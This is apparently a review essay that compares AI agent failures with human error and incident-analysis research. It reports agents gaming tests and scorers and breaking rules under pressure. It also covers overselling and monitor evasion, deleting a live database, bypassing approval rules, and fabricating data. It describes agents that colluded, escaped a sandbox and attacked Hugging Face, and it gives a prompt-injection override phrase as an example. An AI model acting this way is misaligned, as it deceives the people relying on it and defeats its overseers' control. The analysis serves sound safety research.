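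In one case, o3 had to write a fast program, and it returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR suggests such cases were more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR thinks it may have missed many instances.

When METR asked o3 whether that plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no in all ten trials. METR also added instructions to the task, which was to speed up a training script, and ran each version 20 times. The table shows the share of runs in which o3 planned to cheat in its first response, using METR's figures as reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

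| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, all of these differences could be due to chance. A single "no" from o3 afterwards is also weak evidence about what it represented while planning, but an instruction not to cheat was hard to misunderstand.

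METR knew of only one case of a contractor doing something similar, although contractors earned bonuses for good scores. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw. So it is unclear how much of the gap reflects greater human honesty.

### Impossible tasks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built programming tasks that an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. They changed the tests to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. One version used 349 realistic bug-fixing tasks that can involve many files, and the other used 103 short programming puzzles.

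GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks in which one expected result was wrong, 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other, and 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong result. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. A few passes may have resulted from misunderstandings. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 justified matching a wrong test as preserving compatibility with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misread the task.

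The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests when told only to implement the specification and pass all the tests without changing them, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. On the bug-fixing tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

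That effect may have been weak partly because the scaffold kept returning failed submissions to agents until they ran out of turns, even though they had been instructed to stop when they found a faulty test. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

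For GPT-5 and o3, much of the cheating therefore resembles a necessary violation, because it largely disappeared once the models had a permitted way out. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.1, or o3's behaviour on METR's training-script task, which o3 could have attempted honestly.

### Rule-breaking under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents break explicit rules. Each scenario gave an agent a job, a safe tool and a forbidden tool that would do the same job. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the fault wasn't its own. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people, each raising the pressure with, for example, a closer deadline or a larger financial loss.

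Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. When asked, they said more than 99% of the time that the tool was not allowed. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the final rate to 64.2%, although the warning about its consequences was the same. The name change raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of pressure, because each message also gave the agent up to 12 more turns to use the forbidden tool. The table's last column is calculated as if an agent's chance of breaking the rule stayed at its starting level for all 13 stages.

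| Model | Before pressure | By the end | Expected by the end at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

The last column is probably too high, because a given model may never make a forbidden call in some scenarios, however many chances it gets. A result below that column therefore doesn't rule out an effect of pressure, but only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds it. A control group that received neutral messages would show how much of the other models' increases came from pressure and how much from extra opportunities. Sehwag and colleagues also report that some models made over 90% of their forbidden calls right after a pressure message. This supports an effect of pressure, although each message also restarted agents that had given up.

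### Evidence from 2026

Later evaluations have found agents taking shortcuts on longer and more realistic tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permitted scope to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. For this view, METR relied more on incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to benchmarks like PropensityBench. It also said that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

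According to a published summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.7% for o3, which covers all runs on a set that includes much shorter tasks.

Rogero's review collects other cases. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues against building superhuman AI. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at early versions of tasks in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its code. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated on the same set-up. Rogero reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though their cheating methods have become more sophisticated.

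Another case shows that the label depends on the setting. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of bug-fixing tasks, and the model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. That is cheating in a test of skill, but a programmer at work who finds an existing fix and checks that it applies has done the job well.

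Records of ordinary use show lower rates of serious misconduct. *SWE-chat* is a public collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used automated judges to look for overselling and monitor evasion in those sessions and in Transluce's own. Overselling means making false or overconfident claims about the agent's work, such as declaring an incomplete task done. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission.

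| Severe behaviour | Sessions from SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The large gap between the two sets suggests that rates depend on the users, the tasks or the models, but the figures don't show which. Even so, a developer who runs 50 such sessions at a 2% rate should expect about one severe case.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from a heavy user's experience, that agents often oversell their work on tasks that are hard to check. The author cautions that his difficult, long-running tasks probably make the problem more common and more visible than it is for most users.

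### Saving effort and pursuing a score

Nurses who work around a scanner usually want to save time or give a patient a drug. Many nurses would have no reason to stick a barcode to a cart if the wristbands scanned reliably. The engineers Vaughan studied wanted to launch on schedule and believed they could do so safely.

An agent's motive, if the word applies, probably comes from training. Developers train models by reinforcing outputs that score well, but the scores only approximate what the developers want. For example, a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so cheating there is evidence of a tendency it learned earlier. Rogero cites a 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues in which o3 became more likely to follow the grader's preferences over people's instructions as its training progressed.

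Saving effort explains the agents' behaviour less well. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that are normally easy. They suggest that on a hard task, an agent may need to understand much of the code before it can find a shortcut. But Rogero cites a study by Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. The findings may differ because only Thaman's tasks could be passed honestly.

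The difference in motive affects which remedies work. Blocking one workaround often leads people to find another, and Rogero describes the same pattern in agents. When developers blocked certain ways of looking up answers, agents looked for others, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Managers can remove nurses' reason for the workaround by fixing the wristbands. Better tests and fewer loopholes help with agents, but the tendency to pursue the score remains unless training changes it.

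Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One partial remedy was to tell the model during training that the shortcut was allowed. The model still took shortcuts, but doing so no longer broke its instructions, so training didn't reinforce breaking them. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in the remedy.

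An agent can't drift in quite the way Vaughan's engineers did, because its model ordinarily stays the same from one run to the next. Drift can happen during training, when each successful shortcut makes the next more likely. It can also happen among an agent's supervisors, who may come to treat a missing check as normal if the agent has skipped it many times without harm.

### Recognizing when to stop

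Agents can respond to some unexpected events. They can work around a missing file or a failed command, and they tolerated the tool faults that Rabanser and colleagues introduced, although they rarely encountered one. The evidence that they can monitor, learn and anticipate is weaker. They monitor their own errors unreliably, and they learn from one run to the next only through stored notes or further training. Most tests give them a predefined task, which leaves little to anticipate.

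It is harder to recognize when to change the goal, stop or ask for help. In PropensityBench, the safe tool never worked, so an agent that refused to break the rule had to give up or keep trying in vain. On average, agents gave up at 20.4% of the pressure stages. GPT-4o had the highest share, at 52.1%, yet still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of scenarios, often after refusing at earlier stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up at 5.2% of stages and used the tool in 79.0% of scenarios.

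Agents sometimes revise a goal without telling anyone. The summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* describes agents that did an easier version of a hard task, justified the change to themselves and overstated what they had achieved. A person who revises a goal well tells whoever depends on the result. If a man looking after his neighbour's cat stops giving it its drug but keeps ticking the chart, the neighbour will wrongly believe the cat had every dose.

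*Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* concludes that the coding agent it studied did not, on its own, test its work as a user would, and leaves open how common this is among other agents. An agent that never tests this way is unlikely to notice when its work passes the tests but fails to serve its purpose.

Agents can also adapt too little. In tests by Han and colleagues, one agent copied a folder name from a template although the task specified a different one. Other agents adapt where they should not. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Telling agents to be more flexible would make failures like the deletion more likely, and telling them to follow instructions more strictly might make failures like the copied folder name more common. To separate the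 two cases, developers can mark which instructions are limits that the agent must never cross and which are defaults that it may change if it says so.

Testing this requires measuring how often an agent carries on when it should stop, using impossible tasks, and how often it stops when it could have finished, using the same tasks with correct tests. An agent that flags every difficulty would score perfectly on the impossible tasks but be useless in practice, so the small loss that Zhong and colleagues saw on ordinary tasks matters as much as the fall in cheating.

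For now, people supply most of the adaptive capacity when agents do the work, and Bainbridge's argument applies to them. Auste Simkute and colleagues argued in 2024 that generative AI moves people from producing work to evaluating it, and tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. A programmer who hands routine coding to an agent sees less of the code, and then has to judge the cases the agent handled badly. Automated monitors help only partly. The Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for cheating caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the bug-fixing tasks, where a person would also find the cheating hardest to see.

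## Incident investigations and layered defenses

Most errors and shortcuts do no harm because something stops them in time. After an accident, investigators have to explain why nothing stopped the error, and many use a model that Reason introduced in 1990.

### Active errors, latent conditions and defenses

James Reason separates two contributions to an accident. Active errors are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the work, and their effects usually appear quickly. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators left in the system earlier, and they can stay harmless for years. Defenses such as alarms, locks and second checks can stop an error from causing harm. Each has gaps, and an accident happens when an error passes through a gap in every one. The best-known drawing of the model shows the defenses as slices of Swiss cheese whose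 holes keep moving and occasionally line up.

The man looking after the cat makes an active error when he opens the vitamins instead of the tablets. The neighbour created a latent condition by keeping the two boxes side by side. Counting the tablets every Sunday is a defense with a gap, because it can't catch Monday's error for six days.

### Three Mile Island, layer by layer

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its core kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

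| Defense | What happened | Latent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Backup water supply | The pumps started, but two closed valves blocked the water for eight minutes | Staff had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier |
| Indicator light for the relief valve | Operators believed the valve had closed | The light showed the signal to the valve, not its position |
| Temperature readings in the pipe beyond the valve | Operators discounted the high readings | The valves had been leaking for some time, so high readings seemed normal |
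| Emergency cooling | It started automatically, and operators cut it back | Training warned against overfilling the system, and no gauge showed the water level in the core |
| Lessons from earlier events | Operators didn't know that this could happen | A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the warning hadn't reached them |
| Containment building | It kept in most of the radioactive material | |

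The most damaging active error was cutting back the emergency cooling. Operators did this because the water level was rising in the tank that controls the system's pressure, which normally means the system has plenty of water. With the relief valve open, however, the level rose while the core was losing water. The leak stopped when a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had a backup valve closed. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted. The supervisor's intervention fits Woods's finding that a newcomer often corrects a wrong diagnosis.

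The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators' actions had turned a minor event into a serious one. But it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to pass on earlier lessons.

### Criticisms of the model

Critics object that the model is too linear. It shows an error passing through one defense after another, whereas the weaknesses at Three Mile Island affected each other. The old leak made the temperature readings uninformative, which helped hide the stuck valve. Leveson and Hollnagel also argue that accidents can come from interactions between parts that each work as intended, so an investigator looking only for holes may miss these interactions.

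The model can also explain almost any accident after the fact. Every large organization has some outdated procedures and gaps in training, so an investigator who looks for latent conditions will find them. Organizations with the same weaknesses may run for years without an accident. Reason himself later asked whether investigators were searching too widely for causes.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the decisions that led to it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues published a related experiment in which 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

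The model is easier to defend as a guide to where investigators should look. At Three Mile Island, they can use it to identify the misleading indicator light and the unshared warning, which would have caused problems for the next crew too. They can test whether such a condition matters by checking whether it is less common at similar plants that had no accident, or whether related errors fall after a fix. To limit hindsight bias, investigators can reconstruct what people knew at each moment before judging their actions.

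### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds the system and gives limited immunity to people who report. NASA states in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify or validate the reports. It also cautions that they can't show how often events happen or establish a stable trend, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry*.

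Suppose NASA receives 40 reports in a year of pilots lining up with the wrong runway. If the reports are accurate and describe different events, it happened at least 40 times. The reports don't show how many other pilots made the same error without reporting it, or how many landings there were. If 60 reports arrive the next year, pilots may be making more errors, flying more or reporting more readily. The 1962 study of nurses suggests that a very large share of errors can go unreported.

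### Records of agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts methods from human factors research, including an aviation scheme that traces accidents from unsafe acts up to organizational decisions. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffold.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, including an ambiguous request, excessive access to tools or a web page with hidden instructions.
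- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent notices information, understands it, makes decisions or carries them out.

Cognitive errors correspond roughly to Reason's active errors, and many system factors are latent conditions. Contextual factors can be either. To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, which public reports rarely include. Some companies delete logs after 30 days by default, so the logs may be gone before anyone asks for them.

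An incident in July 2025 illustrates the scheme. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, then wrote that it had done so without permission. The deletion was a cognitive error in the framework's terms and possibly a violation in Reason's. The contextual factor was that the agent had access to live data and could run destructive commands without approval for each one. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, so nothing in the system enforced it. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That separation would have protected the data whatever caused the agent's error.

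The Agent Incident Registry contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, including the Replit deletion. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. They also recorded whether each event harmed anyone.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
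| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a security weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the records, 38% involve actual harm, but this figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. If security researchers published twice as many weaknesses, the figure would fall even if agents were no safer. The mix can also create misleading patterns. Among incidents in which a generative AI system acted, harm occurred in 8% of those with simple assistants and 54% of those with fully autonomous systems. Across the full catalogue, the figures were 42% and 45% when Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources.

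For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, so the registry can't support the layer-by-layer analysis that is possible for Three Mile Island. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security benchmark, involve an attacker, so none covers the kind of failure that happened at Replit.

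Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two other public databases and identified 12 ways that the interaction between a person and an agent can fail. An incident can fall under more than one of these.

| Stage | Failures, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| During the work | Agent goes beyond what the user delegated (261), unclear source of information (224), unclear role (88), too little control for the user (81), limited visibility (38) |
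| After something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time (152), no time to intervene (60), an attempt to stop the agent or take over fails (42), no effective repair (42) |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts (56), users become unhealthily dependent (54), the agent's authority extends beyond its original purpose (44) |

These counts describe what people reported, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between them. They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, and in 65% of the incidents the user took part in each step. They also checked 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, they missed about 230, or a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

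Individual cases are more informative about defenses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that in December 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The approval rule was a sound defense, but the access settings contained a latent condition that let the agent avoid it.

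### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use a security weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, and to use only the weakness specified in the task. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

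Agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also reached the internet through this server, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories during the attack.

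The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to steal the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a pass on impossible tasks. Locking away the solutions would have removed only the first motive.

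The agents' active errors were mostly violations. They recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they thought the results would help other agents. OpenAI's staff also made decisions that let the activity continue. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control. The responders took the server offline and fixed the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents set up another message board and reached the internet through a different flaw.

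| Defense | How it failed | Latent condition |
|---|---|---|
| The models' restraint | Agents knowingly broke the rules | Training had sometimes rewarded getting around limits |
| Separation between agents | They exchanged messages through the server | The agents shared the server and its login credentials |
| No internet access | They got out through the same server | The server's software had undiscovered flaws |
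| Safeguards used in public products | They weren't running | OpenAI had left them off to measure the models' full abilities |
| Monitoring and response | Alerts led to repairs but didn't end the tests | Leaders responsible for incidents didn't see the significance of the message board |
| Hugging Face's protections | Agents used stolen access and software flaws | Users' credentials were exposed on the internet |

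The defenses were less independent than the table suggests. The separation between agents and the block on internet access both depended on one server, so they had a common cause of failure. As in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, the test environment was less closed than the people running it believed. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal.

The missing safeguards probably mattered too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and scaffold from its public coding product could cut attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99%. An automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But a reviewer depends on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of transcripts, in what looked like small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed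 affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Judging the responders fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the responders on 27 June already knew about the message board, whereas a light misled the operators at Three Mile Island, so hindsight bias accounts for less of the criticism in OpenAI's case.

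The independent investigation covers the active errors much better than the latent conditions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week of the attack. Their agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

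### Seven hundred agents looking for gaps

Reason's Swiss cheese model fits the latent conditions in this case well, but it is less suited to explaining the agents' cooperation. In the model, holes in the defenses line up by chance, whereas these agents searched for gaps and told each other what they found.

Suppose 1,200 agents try to get through three barriers, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way through each one. If they work alone, an agent has to get through all three barriers itself, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.12%. If they share every discovery, only one agent has to find a way through each barrier, and the group is almost certain to get through. Making each barrier ten times harder to pass would still leave the group about a one in three chance. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, but under these assumptions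 preventing the agents from sharing discoveries reduces the risk more than strengthening every barrier tenfold.

The cooperation also makes it harder to identify the active error. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed work on. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% joined quickly, though at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. An investigator who read only one run might find a failed test and a few requests for help. Applying Reason's scheme requires knowing what a person intended and how the action went wrong, but here much of the plan existed only in messages between agents, so investigators had to reconstruct it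 from the message board and individual runs.

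## Side-by-side comparisons and agent errors with no human counterpart

Categories from human error research fit many agent failures at least loosely, but a few failures seem to have no human counterpart. Three tests help decide whether an agent's error is one of these.

- People in the same position don't make it. They need the same task, information and time, because a rushed or misinformed person may do exactly what the agent did.
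- It doesn't follow human difficulty. The agent fails at something people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard.
- It comes from a mechanism that people lack.

An error can pass one test and fail the others.

### The same sixteen jobs

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents directly on 16 computer tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a logo. They hired three professionals for each task and also gave it to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running on GPT-4o and on Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded what each worker did and used a language model to turn the recordings into lists of steps.

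People's and agents' lists of steps overlapped by 83%, almost always in the same order, but the similarity depends on how finely the steps are divided. At the next level of detail, agents' steps had a 35% match with those of people who wrote programs and a 7% match with those of people who used ordinary software, because agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design. People also reread the instructions during long tasks, which agents seldom did.

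The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88% less time. The comparison is rough because it included only three people per task. About a quarter of the human workflows also involved AI tools, so the results don't show how people perform entirely on their own.

### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models fail where people would expect. They gave questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing to 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They rated each question by the percentage of people they expected to fail it, such as 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 97% for a 16-letter anagram.

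Models generally did worse on harder questions, as people do, but they made errors at every difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Newer models were right more often overall, but they gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided answering. People checking the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. The study calls the newer models less reliable because users couldn't find a range of questions where they could safely stop checking.

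These models are old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples can't show how common such failures are. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of candidates. GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of them when it had to answer at once and 93.2% when it could reason first. People who had to answer without working would do badly too, so a fair comparison has to let the model reason.

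The human error rate explained 18% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models reasoned before answering, and 27% when they didn't. Human difficulty therefore predicts which questions models miss, but only weakly. The link may be weak partly because the models scored so high that there was little variation to explain. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, missed only about two of the 339 questions. Park and colleagues also converted multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, so the models didn't take quite the same exam as the candidates.

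*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found a similarly loose relationship for code deliberately made hard to read. For small reasoning models, the correlation between model and human accuracy on a task was between 0.30 and 0.47. For other small models, it was near zero.

Models don't reliably predict which questions people will find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models tend to agree with one another about difficulty but diverge from real students.

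### What people infer from a model's successes

People usually judge a colleague's ability from a few examples. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people apply this reasoning to models. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

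Their worked example shows how a more capable model can be less accurate in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. If a user sees what the first model can do and gives it ten arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. If the user sees the second model do multivariable calculus and is persuaded to give it ten questions of each kind, it gets 20 out of 30 right.

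Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them. Vafa and colleagues predicted those choices from the survey and didn't observe people using the models for real work, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. A laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), also found that people project human preferences, including their own, onto AI models.

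### Records of work that never happened

Wang, Shao and colleagues asked people and AI agents to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. People found this trivial. One agent had trouble reading the images, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and delivered it, without mentioning this even in its written reasoning. When the researchers gave the agent a person's workflow, reading the bills one by one and then combining the results, it completed the task correctly, so the task was within its ability. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that training may reward an agent for producing an output without checking how it got there. They don't report how often agents invented data.

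Smaller fabrications are also common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes agents calling tools that don't exist, and a study in which models tended to make up a missing detail instead of asking the user for it.

People falsify records too. Some do it knowingly, like a nurse who signs for a check she skipped. Others confabulate, giving a false account that they believe. Confabulation is best known in patients with memory damage, but healthy people also do it. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

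Fabricated work by agents has only partial human counterparts in fraud and confabulation. The result resembles fraud, but the cause may be different. A dishonest clerk knows the figures are false and usually has a reason to hide it, whereas nothing the agent wrote shows that it distinguished invented figures from real ones. Confabulation mostly concerns a person's own past or reasons, and healthy people rarely confabulate a whole table of invoices.

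### Text taken as an instruction

An agent that reads a web page, email or document may follow instructions planted there by someone it doesn't work for. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this attack in 2023 and called it indirect prompt injection. "InjecAgent" (2024) reported that an agent using GPT-4 followed planted instructions in about 24% of cases. That rate is probably out of date, because developers have since trained models to resist such attacks, but the weakness comes from how agents work. The scaffold sends the user's request and the web page's text to the model as parts of one text, and the model has to learn to respect the labels that mark where each part came from.

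The closest human error is obeying a forged order. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which an unknown caller, claiming to be a doctor, told nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the drug's label. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. People also forget where they learned something and may later treat a rumour as an instruction from their manager.

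The nurses, however, were deceived about who was giving the order, whereas an agent can follow planted text that doesn't claim to come from anyone in authority, even while the source is still in its context. If the man looking after the cat found a leaflet in the kitchen that said "Ignore your earlier instructions and post the house keys to this address", he might wonder who wrote it, but he wouldn't post the keys. People do obey some anonymous text, such as a fake "out of order" sign on a cash machine, so the difference isn't absolute. Still, this error has the strongest claim to having no human counterpart, because people easily avoid the crude versions and don't receive instructions and reading material in a single stream of text.

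### A shopkeeper with a blazer

In 2025 Anthropic had an agent called Claudius, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, a real version of the simulated business in Vending-Bench. On 31 March, according to The Decoder, the agent described a business deal with a nonexistent "Sarah" from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. When an employee pointed out that she didn't exist, the agent threatened to change suppliers. It later claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next day it promised to deliver orders wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

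The Engadget article *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* reports that the agent repeatedly contacted building security after employees told it that it had no body. According to PC Gamer, it then invented a meeting in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fools' joke. After that it went back to running the shop.

The invented meeting resembles confabulation, since the agent gave a tidy explanation for its behaviour without information about the cause. The earlier claims resemble source errors, in which people remember imagined events as real. The man with the cat, for example, may be sure he gave the tablet because he pictured himself doing it. But even confused people are almost never wrong about having a body, because they have constant evidence of it. A model learns from text in which people write about their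 own meetings and clothes, and a message from a shopkeeper might well mention a blazer. This probably made such messages easy to produce, but nobody has established what triggered them.

The episode passes the first and third tests, but it is a single case. Engadget quotes Anthropic warning against predicting many more like it. Anthropic concluded that the agent had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully, but saw clear ways to fix most of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable with newer models and tools, although people could still manipulate the agent.

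### Different results from identical attempts

Models can both succeed and fail on the same task under the same conditions, as the agents tested by Rabanser and colleagues did. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as medical assessment tools, running each three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. They divide error into two parts:

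error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is the scatter of its attempts around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the variance's share of the total error. For coding tasks, it scores each test as 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. The table applies the error-incoherence formula to a single test.

| Passes in 10 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Inconsistent share |
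|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For one test, the share is the chance that a new attempt would pass after the agent fails, which always equals the pass rate. A high share therefore means only that trying again would often fix the agent's failures, not that the agent is bad.

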